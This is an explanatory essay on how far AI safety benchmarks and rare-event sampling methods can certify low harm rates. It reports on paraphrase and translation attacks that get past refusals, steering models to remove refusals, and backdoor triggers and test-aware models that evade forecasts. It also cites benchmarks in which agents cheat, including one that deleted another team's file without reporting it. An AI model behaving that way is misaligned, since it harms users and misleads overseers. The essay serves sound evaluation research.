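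Two of the suites, XSTest and SafetyBench, don't measure harmful output. The 250 XSTest prompts that Kaur counts are safe requests that an overcautious model might refuse, so a model that granted every request, even dangerous ones, would get a perfect score. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Its 2,100-question subset also leaves out items with highly sensitive keywords, so the largest suite in the audit may omit some of the most important subjects. Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things, but she puts them on one scale because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about releasing a model.

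*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) also lists small samples among the main faults of safety datasets, but much larger datasets now exist. *SafetyFlow* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that built a benchmark of about 22,500 prompts in four days. If those prompts were independent, a model that failed on one in 10,000 would have about an 11% chance of showing no failures, compared with 95% on AdvBench. The developers stopped at that size because further prompts were mostly redundant.

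### Telling two models apart

Developers also use benchmarks to show that a new model is safer than the last one. A benchmark's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Kaur estimated it for an older model that fails on 1% of prompts and a newer one that fails on 0.5%. For each suite, she simulated 8,000 pairs of test runs, drawing the failures at random, and counted how often a standard significance test identified the newer model as safer. A difference counted as significant only if two equally safe models would produce one at least that large no more than about 5% of the time.

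Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with HarmBench at 18.7% and AdvBench at 22.6%. On AdvBench, the older model would fail about five times and the newer one two or three times, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. If the newer model failed twice, the older one would have to fail at least seven times for the difference to be statistically significant. Reaching the usual target of 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, seven times as many as AdvBench has. When the older model's harm rate is 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites reach 80% power.

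A suite can therefore be too small to show that one model is safer than another but large enough to put an upper limit on a single model's harm rate. Kaur stresses this difference because the power figures alone would make a clean result look worse than it is.

Her simulation treats the two test runs as independent, whereas developers usually give both models the same prompts. In the most favourable case, the newer model fails only on prompts that the older one also fails. The tester can then ignore every prompt on which the two agree. Five disagreements that all favour the newer model would be significant, since equally safe models would split that way only one time in 32. About 1,350 prompts would give 80% power, which is still more than twice as many as AdvBench contains.

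All these figures depend on the assumed harm rates, which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative". The assumed 1% rate is small compared with the effect of the scoring rule. Zhang found that rewording an AI judge's instructions, without changing their structure or framing, moved a model's counted harm rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

### How many prompts concern one harm?

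Kaur makes her claims about one harm category at a time, and laboratories using her reporting template would do the same. But when she says that AdvBench can be used to certify a category with a 1% harm rate, she counts all 520 prompts, which cover a broad range of harmful subjects. More than half of them would have to be about the same harm to supply even the 299 prompts that the 5% standard requires.

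HarmBench has seven subject categories, according to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026). Its 400 prompts average 57 per category. If a model responds safely to all 57, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 5.1%, or about one in 20. A model that failed on 1% of prompts would have a 56% chance of passing all 57. SafetyBench's subset has 300 questions in each of its seven categories, one more than needed to bring that chance below 5%, but they are multiple-choice questions.

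Merging suites helps only modestly. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) drew on both AdvBench and HarmBench for an experiment on wording in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. Their final set had 370 requests in four categories, with at most 100 in each. Zero failures on 100 prompts gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

A developer can still use a whole suite to put an upper bound on the harm rate across all its categories, but the rate in a single category could be much higher. If all the failures fell in one of seven equal categories, an overall rate of 1% would mean a rate of 7% in that category. Kaur's conclusion that public suites are already adequate for common harms therefore holds for the overall rate, but mostly not for the single categories she applies it to.

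### Near-copies and the design effect

The prompts within a category may also be near-copies of each other. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Kaur corrects for related prompts with the design effect, a formula from survey research, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. If the prompts come in families of *m*, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family, then

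design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the model always treats the whole family alike. If the harm rate is 1% and the correlation is 0.1, a model that fails on one prompt has about an 11% chance of failing on any other prompt in the same family.

The formula comes from adding up variances. Each result shares part of its variation with the m − 1 others in its family, so the variance of the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. Doubling the variance reduces precision as much as halving the number of independent prompts.

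With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. For a rate of one in a hundred, the 5% standard requires 299 prompts and cutting the odds tenfold requires 458. Kaur says AdvBench meets both requirements, but 274 is too few for either. With 25 prompts per family, AdvBench would be equivalent to 153 independent prompts.

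As Kaur notes, the design effect is only a rough guide to a clean result, because it describes the precision of an estimate and not the chance of seeing no failures. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate, scattered around the average. The two methods can disagree about whether a suite meets a standard. This table applies both to AdvBench, with families of ten and an average harm rate of 1%:

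| Correlation within a family | Effective sample size from the design effect | Chance of a clean result, beta-binomial | Independent prompts that would give the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.5% | 520 |
| 0.1 | 274 | 2.6% | 363 |
| 0.3 | 141 | 10.5% | 224 |
| 0.6 | 81 | 28% | 126 |
| 1 | 52 | 59% | 52 |

At a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench still meets the 5% standard under the better model, but a clean result would divide the odds by only about six, short of the tenfold standard. At a correlation of 0.3, AdvBench meets neither standard.

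The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the correlation between close paraphrases. They put each request to five models in five wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, and 27.8% of the requests drew a harmful answer in at least one wording. If the answers to each request had been independent of one another, the figure would have been about 42%. Under the beta-binomial model, the correlation is about 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Kaur's example of 0.1 is therefore probably too optimistic for close paraphrases, although prompts that merely share a subject may be less correlated.

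### What counts as one trial

Kaur's example of unclear counting is Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts held back from training. Four of its responses scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%).

But the four cases are prompts, and Anthropic sampled five responses to every prompt in the set, 1,640 in all. A user receives one response at a time, so the rate per response would be more useful, but the card does not give enough information to calculate it. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. A reader also could not treat the 1,640 responses as independent trials, because in one of the four cases about half of the responses went wrong, far more than the average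 rate would predict. Kaur says that almost no company publishes the figures needed to correct for this.

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) handles the same problem more carefully. It tests whether models give away dangerous biomedical information, using 480 prompts made from 24 scenarios. Each scenario appears in four settings, such as a historical study or a role-play, with five wordings per setting. Because the researchers treat the twenty prompts from one scenario as related, they keep them together when calculating the uncertainty in a model's score. They draw 24 scenarios at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from all the prompts in those scenarios. They repeat this many times to see how much the score varies.

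Of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 gave detailed technical information least often, in 9.2% of its answers, and Qwen 3.7 Max most often, in 64.0%. Complete instructions were much rarer, ranging from 0.2% of answers (one in 480) for Claude Sonnet 5 to 5.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In several of the benchmark's six subject areas, Claude Sonnet 5 gave no detailed information. Each area has 80 prompts, drawn from only four scenarios. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.7% if the prompts were independent, and 53% if the model treated every prompt from a scenario alike. The right figure lies between the two, but the resampling method cannot be used to estimate it, because every sample drawn from a result with no failures also has no failures.

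### Do the prompts resemble real requests?

To see how closely benchmarks match real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries, drawn at random from the opening messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. One of her measures compares the words in two prompts, giving more weight to unusual words, and another uses a neural network to compare the prompts' meanings. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 in wording and 0.19 in meaning, but their average similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 in wording and 0.055 in meaning.

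This gap is not very surprising, since requests on a single theme usually resemble each other more than they resemble general traffic, and few people start a conversation by asking for a bomb. Kaur accepts that her sample covers only ordinary use. A hostile benchmark, she writes, "could sit far from ordinary use and close to real attack traffic", as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks. She knows of none, and she thinks the field needs such a collection more than it needs larger benchmarks.

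More worryingly, Kaur also found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, by two standard measures of the distance between distributions. Two good samples of the attacks that models face should be close together, so at least one of these test sets is probably a poor sample, though the comparison cannot show which.

As Kaur points out, a clean result limits the harm rate only for the mix of requests in the test. Applying the limit to real use takes a linking assumption, which is a claim about how the two mixes are related. For example, a developer might assume that no type of request is more than *w* times as common in real use as in the test. If the model treats each type the same way in both settings, then

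harm rate in use ≤ w × harm rate in the test

This holds because each type of request adds at most *w* times as much to the harm rate in use as it adds to the rate in the test. A clean run of AdvBench puts the test rate below 0.57%. That limits the rate in real use to 5.7% if *w* is 10, but if *w* is 175 the limit reaches 100% and the clean result guarantees nothing. No value of *w* is large enough to cover a type of request that the test leaves out entirely.

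### Does a refusal survive rewording?

A list of a few hundred prompts leaves out nearly every way of phrasing a harmful request. This would not matter if a model that refused a request in one form also refused it in every other. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, define this property as a guarantee that a model that responds safely to one input will respond safely to any other input with the same meaning. If it held, developers would have a strong linking assumption, because each prompt could stand for all its variants.

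Broomfield and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 by splitting requests over several messages, putting them into images and translating them into Welsh and Tamil. The models often lacked the property. On average, single-message text attacks succeeded about as often as attacks spread over several messages, but many individual attacks worked in only one of the two formats. A tester who used only one format would have measured roughly the right success rate but missed many of the weaknesses.

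Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern, and they also separated the effect of wording from that of chance. They tested each request in its original wording and as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. No version was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically significant changes were reductions in harm. Yet between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, received a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other version. When they repeated the original wording five times with output randomness set to its minimum, neither of the two models they checked produced a new failure.

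This matters more when someone can try repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original wording, and to between 6.5% and 14.3% in each of the other four versions. A test that used only the original wording would, if anything, overstate the risk from a person who asks once. But an attacker who tried all five versions would succeed on 27.8% of the requests, nearly twice the rate that test would measure. Three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software, so a more varied set might expose more failures.

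The five models in that experiment are now old, but how a request is presented still makes a large difference to newer ones. In *BioDisclose*, which Zhu and colleagues ran on models such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models gave detailed information 43.2% of the time on average when requests were presented as part of an academic document, compared with 25.8% when the same objectives were presented as role-play.

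### A current test for comparison

Developers can train on any public list, and a model that has seen AdvBench's prompts may refuse them without being safer in general. Gray Swan keeps the items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private to prevent this. The company collects attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. In the latest, held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). These attacks are probably a better guide to real ones than a fixed list from 2023, although people competing for prizes may behave differently from criminals.

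One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

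A small test is enough to detect behaviour this common. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating, a tester would need four independent runs at a cheating rate of 62.8%, 36 at Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0%, and 373 at a rate of 0.8%.

Ranking the best models is harder. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. Reliably distinguishing Opus 5.5 from a model that cheats half as often would take roughly 870 independent runs of each model. Five repeats of the same variant would count as fewer than five independent runs.

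Gray Swan's tests of weapons safeguards also find failures at rates above one in a hundred. A single attack had a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse and a 6.2% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. About 100 independent attacks would give a 95% chance of at least one success against Astra. A test with a few hundred attacks can therefore show that a model fails to meet a strict standard, such as one failure in a billion. Kaur's limit will matter more for these safeguards if they improve enough that tests of this size find no failures.

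## Can better sampling measure failures that ordinary tests miss?

A safety test normally draws answers from the model as it is and counts the harmful ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur accepts that the boundary she draws would move if testers could detect a harm of rate *p* in far fewer than about 1/*p* trials. Statisticians have long had methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to wait for, and several research groups have recently adapted these methods to language models.

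Other sampling methods have to beat plain sampling, which needs about 1/(p × e²) answers to measure a rate *p* with a relative error of *e*. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million answers, and a rate of one in a billion takes about 100 billion. A better method might reduce these numbers by a constant factor, or it might make them grow more slowly as the harm becomes rarer. Only slower growth would meet Kaur's test of "better than O(1/p) scaling".

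Reducing the number of trials by a constant factor would still be useful. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a 20-fold reduction would lower the boundary from 1.4 in 100,000 to about 7 in 10 million. This is only an illustration, because the published reductions apply to estimating a rate and Kaur's boundary applies to clean results. But a harm ten times rarer would still take ten times as many trials, and the new boundary would be about 700 times too high for a harm rate of one in a billion.

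### Sampling from a less safe model

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who draws 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

With importance sampling, the tester draws the answers from a modified, less safe version of the model and then corrects for the modification. Suppose the modified model gives each harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original does. About 20% of its answers are then harmful, so the tester should see about 100 among 500. Each one counts as only 1/2,000 of a harmful answer:

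estimated harm rate = (100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 1/10,000

Real modifications raise some answers more than others, so each answer needs its own weight. For N answers, the general formula is

weight = (answer's probability under the original model) / (its probability under the modified model)

estimated harm rate = (sum of the weights of the harmful answers) / N

The tester can calculate the weights because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

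In the example, the count of 100 would typically vary by about nine in either direction by chance, an error of 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers, 2,500 times as many, to be as accurate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the error into two parts. If *s* is the share of the modified model's answers that are harmful, then

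(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − s)/s + D/s]

The first part is small when the modified model often gives harmful answers. The second depends on D, which is zero if the modification raises every harmful answer by the same factor and grows as the factors become more uneven. Neither part contains the harm rate itself, so if testers could hold *s* and D steady as harms became rarer, they would not need more answers. Beating 1/p is therefore mathematically possible, and the difficulty is finding a good enough modified model.

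### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first used brute force to find out how much a single answer can hide. They put the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, one of the suites in Kaur's audit, to five safety-trained models, without any trick to get round the models' refusals. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

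| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The model always chose its most probable next word for the single answer, while the 10,000 answers included random variation, so the columns differ in method as well as in the number of answers. Still, a benchmark with one answer per request would have missed most of the requests that these models sometimes grant. It would also have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe, although Llama failed on about 32 more requests than Qwen across the 10,000 answers.

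Angell and colleagues made the models less safe by "steering" them, so that they could measure such rates with fewer samples. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a pattern associated with refusing, and partly removed it. To keep the weights from varying too much, they could also blend the steered model with the original or let the original take over after the opening words. They used 10% of the requests to search for the best combination of settings.

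Their estimates matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers were enough to measure a rate of around one in 10,000. The reduction was far smaller than in the idealised example, where every harmful answer had the same weight. In a second experiment, they measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), using 20 leading questions for each. The advantage over plain sampling was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two. This may mean the advantage grows with rarity, but two behaviours are too few to establish a trend.

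### How uneven weights mislead

A modified model can produce many harmful answers and still give a poor estimate, because it may rarely fail in some of the ways the original model does. Suppose the original can fail in two ways, one with a probability of one in a million and the other with a probability of ten in a million. The modified model fails in the first way half the time, but in the second way only one time in a million.

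A tester who draws 1,000 answers will almost certainly see only the first kind of failure and estimate the harm rate at about one in a million, which is 11 times too low. In about one of every 1,000 such tests, an answer of the second kind will turn up with a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 1%, roughly 900 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, as the theory predicts, but nearly every individual test underestimates the harm rate.

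Repeating the test would probably not expose the mistake, because the repeats would give similar results. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size, a standard check on the weights, has the same weakness, because it can look acceptable even when the sample is missing a whole class of failures. Underestimating the failure rate is the dangerous error for a developer who wants to certify a model.

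Long answers make the problem worse because the weights of the individual words multiply. If the modified model's probabilities differ from the original's by just 1% per word, always in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-word answer is off by a factor of about 21,000. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, but Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer directly.

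### Redirecting effort partway through an answer

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model to write every word, instead of the modified model. The tester pauses it at intervals and decides which unfinished answers to continue. The method comes from physicists, who developed it in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind.

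For example, a tester might start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 98 look harmless and two look as though they could turn harmful. The tester continues 50 answers from each group, copying the two suspicious ones to reach 50. Each group keeps its total weight, 0.98 for the harmless group and 0.02 for the suspicious one, so each suspicious copy has a weight of 0.0004. If five of those copies end in harm and nothing else does, the estimated harm rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester sorts the answers, though bad sorting makes it less accurate.

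Their main test used a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, the model wrote a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and the researchers repeated it 40 times for each way of sorting:

| How the method sorted unfinished stories | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity over all words so far, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.16 times |
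| Internal activity at the latest word (two layers), then toxicity score | 1.25 | 2.02 times |
| Internal activity at the latest word (one layer), then toxicity score | 1.19 | 1.01 times |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 0.38 times |
| At random | 2.14 | 0.18 times |

The best setting roughly halves the number of samples needed, and the worst makes the method less than a fifth as efficient as plain sampling. A toxicity score is a poor guide early in a story because the opening words rarely contain anything toxic. The model's internal activity seems to show earlier whether the story will become toxic.

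Even with the best setting, a single estimate was typically off by 2 in 100,000, which is more than the rate being estimated. The reference rate is also uncertain because it comes from about a million plain samples, which at that rate would include only 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be wrong by a quarter.

Liu and colleagues tried the steering method in the same test. The steered model wrote a toxic story 45% of the time, but the estimates varied by 3.7 in 100,000, compared with about 2.9 for plain sampling with the same number of samples. Because toxic stories were so common, nearly all of that error must have come from uneven weights. The method had been 10 to 20 times more efficient than plain sampling on another task, but it was worse on this one, at least when a rival group ran it.

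Sampling from the original model also lets a tester reuse the answers under a broader definition of harm, which is valuable because the results depend so much on the scoring rule. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for a second story opening, the rate of toxic stories rose to 28.9 in 100,000. Re-scored samples from the weighted ensemble gave estimates within 1% to 14% of that rate, depending on the sorting. Estimates from the steered model were 58% too low, because the researchers had tuned it to produce only the most toxic stories.

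### Breaking a rare event into common steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. If the tester has a score that rises as the model gets closer to failure, then

P(failure) = P(reaching level 1) × P(reaching level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

The tester runs a batch of trials, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and makes small random changes to them, accepting only changes that keep the score above the cutoff for that tenth. This gives a new batch from which to select the next tenth. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes five such steps, because 0.1⁵ is 0.00001. In the ideal case, where the trials at each step are independent, 1,000 trials per step would measure the rate to within about 21%. That is 5,000 trials in total, while plain sampling would need 2.2 million for the same precision.

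At a rate of one in a billion, the same accuracy would take nine levels of 1,800 trials, or 16,200 in all. The harm is 10,000 times rarer, but measuring it takes only about three times as many trials, a much smaller increase than under 1/p scaling. This depends on having a good score and a reliable way to produce new trials at each level.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested an adaptive version, which sets the levels as it goes. They used three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a random input would make a particular word the model's top prediction for the next word. The score was the gap between that word and its strongest competitor. For each of eight types of input, they chose 256 words with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and compared the estimates with the results of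 4.3 billion plain samples.

They changed the numbers inside the model rather than the text, since those numbers vary smoothly and are easier to adjust in small steps. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the best older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to guess too high. A developer certifying a model might reasonably prefer it for that reason. Parulekar and Liu also concede that some of the internal states they reach may not correspond to any real text, and they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

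Splitting can also work using only a model's responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to prompts, looking for ones that make a model write extremely long responses or repeat itself endlessly. The first level takes up to 1,000 trials and each further level takes 900, so measuring a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes 900 more trials, not ten times as many. With 3,700 trials, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its medium reasoning setting, would exceed 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on 2.33 prompts in 10,000. Plain sampling with as many trials would probably have found one such prompt or none.

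Length suits this method because a 2,000-token response is visibly closer to 6,000 tokens than a 500-token one. Harmfulness is much harder to score this way. If a judge gives every refusal a zero, and over 90% of answers are refusals, the tester cannot tell which refusals came closest to failing and so has nothing to select in the first step. Liu and colleagues' use of internal activity suggests one way around this, but it requires access to the model's internals.

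### Rare answers and rare prompts

Angell, Liu and Yang all hold the prompt fixed and measure how often the model gives a rare answer. A developer also has to worry about rare prompts, because the harm rate in use is an average over all the prompts people send.

If every prompt had the same one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, measuring that chance accurately on a single prompt would give the model's overall failure rate. But if the model always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the rest, one answer is enough to show whether a prompt causes a failure, so better sampling of answers doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed.

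Real models seem to lie between these extremes, with very large differences between prompts. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword each of 309 of their requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was 9 in 10 million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. The average over all 26 wordings would be at least 0.7%, almost entirely because of rewordings that a test of the original would have missed. When the researchers drew plain samples from the wordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner.

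In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a test set to rare prompts. They estimate the chance of harm for each prompt in the set, take the highest of these values, and use extreme-value theory (the statistics of maximums) to predict the maximum among many more prompts.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 100 of 10,000 test prompts have a chance of harm above one in a million, ten have a chance above one in 10,000, and one has a chance above one in 100. Each hundredfold rise in the chance of harm cuts the number of prompts by a factor of ten. If the pattern continues, a set of 100,000 prompts will contain about one that produces harm almost every time. Yet a test with one answer for each of the original 10,000 prompts would probably have found no failures.

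Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. To reduce sampling, they sometimes replaced the chance of any harmful answer with the probability of one fixed harmful text, which a tester can calculate directly. Testers could now use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues tried a related prediction on their own data. If F is the share of test prompts whose chance of harm is at or below some threshold, then the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is

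1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of test prompts exceed the threshold, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The researchers used a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to make accurate predictions about the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both.

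Any forecast of this kind assumes that the rarest prompts follow the same pattern as the less rare ones. That assumption would fail for a model with a hidden trigger, such as a password that switches off its safeguards, because testing without the password would not reveal the trigger. A forecast also cannot correct for a model that detects when it is being tested, since every estimate would then describe its behaviour under test.

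### Checking the estimates

The judge's mistakes matter more as the harm becomes rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would still have a 63% chance of at least one flagged answer in 10,000 attempts at a request. Some of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be false alarms. Importance sampling does not remove them, because it estimates how often the original model gives answers the judge would flag. To measure a harm rate of one in a million, a tester would need a judge that wrongly flags far fewer than one safe answer in a million.

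Many of the smallest estimates also can't be checked. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, but their brute-force comparison used only 10,000 answers per request. Even at a true rate of one in 10,000, that many answers would have a 37% chance of including no harmful ones. They also left out requests with no brute-force failures, which would have included most of the rarest cases. Parulekar and Liu used 4.3 billion samples for comparison, but an event with a one-in-a-billion chance would appear only about four times in them.

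Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by choosing events whose true rate they could calculate accurately. They measured how often a particular word would appear anywhere in a passage. At each step, the model assigns a probability to writing that word next, even when it writes something else. To calculate the true rate, they added up these probabilities until the word first appeared, then averaged the totals over many passages. For the rarest events, the calculated rate had a standard error of 1.3% or less. There is no comparable shortcut for harmful meaning, because no single word defines it.

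*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to test for memorised text by searching through probable continuations instead of sampling at random. In one example, the search established that the model would reproduce a passage almost word for word at least about 1% of the time, using about as much computation as 20 samples. This minimum can show that a model is risky, but certifying a model as safe requires a guaranteed maximum, which the search does not provide.

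Most of these methods also need access that outsiders lack. Steering and Yang's method both require the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weighted ensemble can run on a score alone, but in the story test that version did worse than plain sampling. Developers can use all of these methods on their own models, but outside testers of commercial models would mostly have to rely on methods like the one Eshra and colleagues used. Their rates apply to strings of 40 tokens (word fragments) that a small second model helped generate, which people wouldn't normally type. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts. In tests on open models, replacing the second model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100.

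### Has anyone beaten 1/p?

Yang and colleagues come closest to the demonstration that Kaur asked for. They train the modified model automatically. Each round of training makes the target event more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original. The penalty becomes stronger when the weights grow too uneven. The training can start without any example of the rare event, which matters because finding one by plain sampling would take about 1/p attempts.

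They tested more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. For words with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training. On GPT-2, 128 samples from the trained model were enough for a rough estimate, whereas plain sampling would need at least 10 million to expect one example.

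An 800-fold reduction in samples would, on its own, lower Kaur's boundary only to about 1.7 in 100 million. But 128 samples is so far below 1/p that a constant 10- or 20-fold reduction cannot explain it. Together with the mathematics of splitting, this is good evidence that the number of samples needed to measure some rare events can grow more slowly than 1/p.

Kaur's condition is narrower: she asks for better scaling "in the rare-harm regime", and none of these studies has shown that. Yang's main results concern the appearance of single words, with smaller case studies on combinations of words and on text that a simple classifier scored as profane. Eshra studied runaway responses. Angell's and Liu's groups did test harmful answers, but they confirmed their estimates only down to rates of about one in 100,000, and the rarest of those came from a model that writes children's stories. On Llama-3.1-8B,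 Liu and colleagues tested requests with harm rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for a plain test of ordinary size to detect.

Kaur's impossibility result, Theorem 2, would still hold even if importance sampling and splitting were shown to measure rare failures. The theorem covers independent trials that each yield one label, "harmful" or "harmless". Importance sampling also uses the probability of every word, and splitting uses a score and chooses new trials based on earlier ones, so neither method meets the theorem's assumptions. Both could count as the "non-benchmark evidence" that Kaur wants laboratories to rely on below the boundary. However, these methods undermine any wider conclusion that sampling cannot measure harms that rare.

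In Yang's tests with 128 samples, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. Such estimates are far too rough to tell a risky model from one with half its harm rate, which is the comparison Kaur usually makes. They could usually distinguish rates that differed by a factor of a thousand, so they could still be useful to a developer who set the acceptable rate that far below the unacceptable one.

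## How do other fields certify systems whose failures are too rare to test for?

Doctors had to interpret results with no failures long before AI developers did. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 100 times without a death will want to tell the next patient that it is safe. Hanley and Lippman-Hand addressed how to interpret such a record in their 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which Kaur credits in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

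Their answer is the rule of three, the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials. It comes from taking logarithms of the exact equation for the 95% upper bound, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is now the death rate:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

The left-hand side is close to −np when *p* is small, so the bound is about 3/n. The surgeon's 100 operations are consistent with a death rate of up to 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They wrote during a boom in endoscopic (keyhole) surgery, when surgeons were claiming death rates of zero.

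### Flight software

Aviation requires much lower failure rates than surgery. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a system met the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

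In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long a test would take. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Kaur cites neither paper, though both contain a version of her impossibility result and were published 33 years before hers.

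AI developers have one advantage in that they can run thousands of copies of a model. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight system. The number of inputs also matters more than the number of hours. If a system received only one input a month, and a tester could try each input in a tenth of a second, the wait would shrink to 16 days. A popular chatbot, by contrast, receives a billion or more inputs a day.

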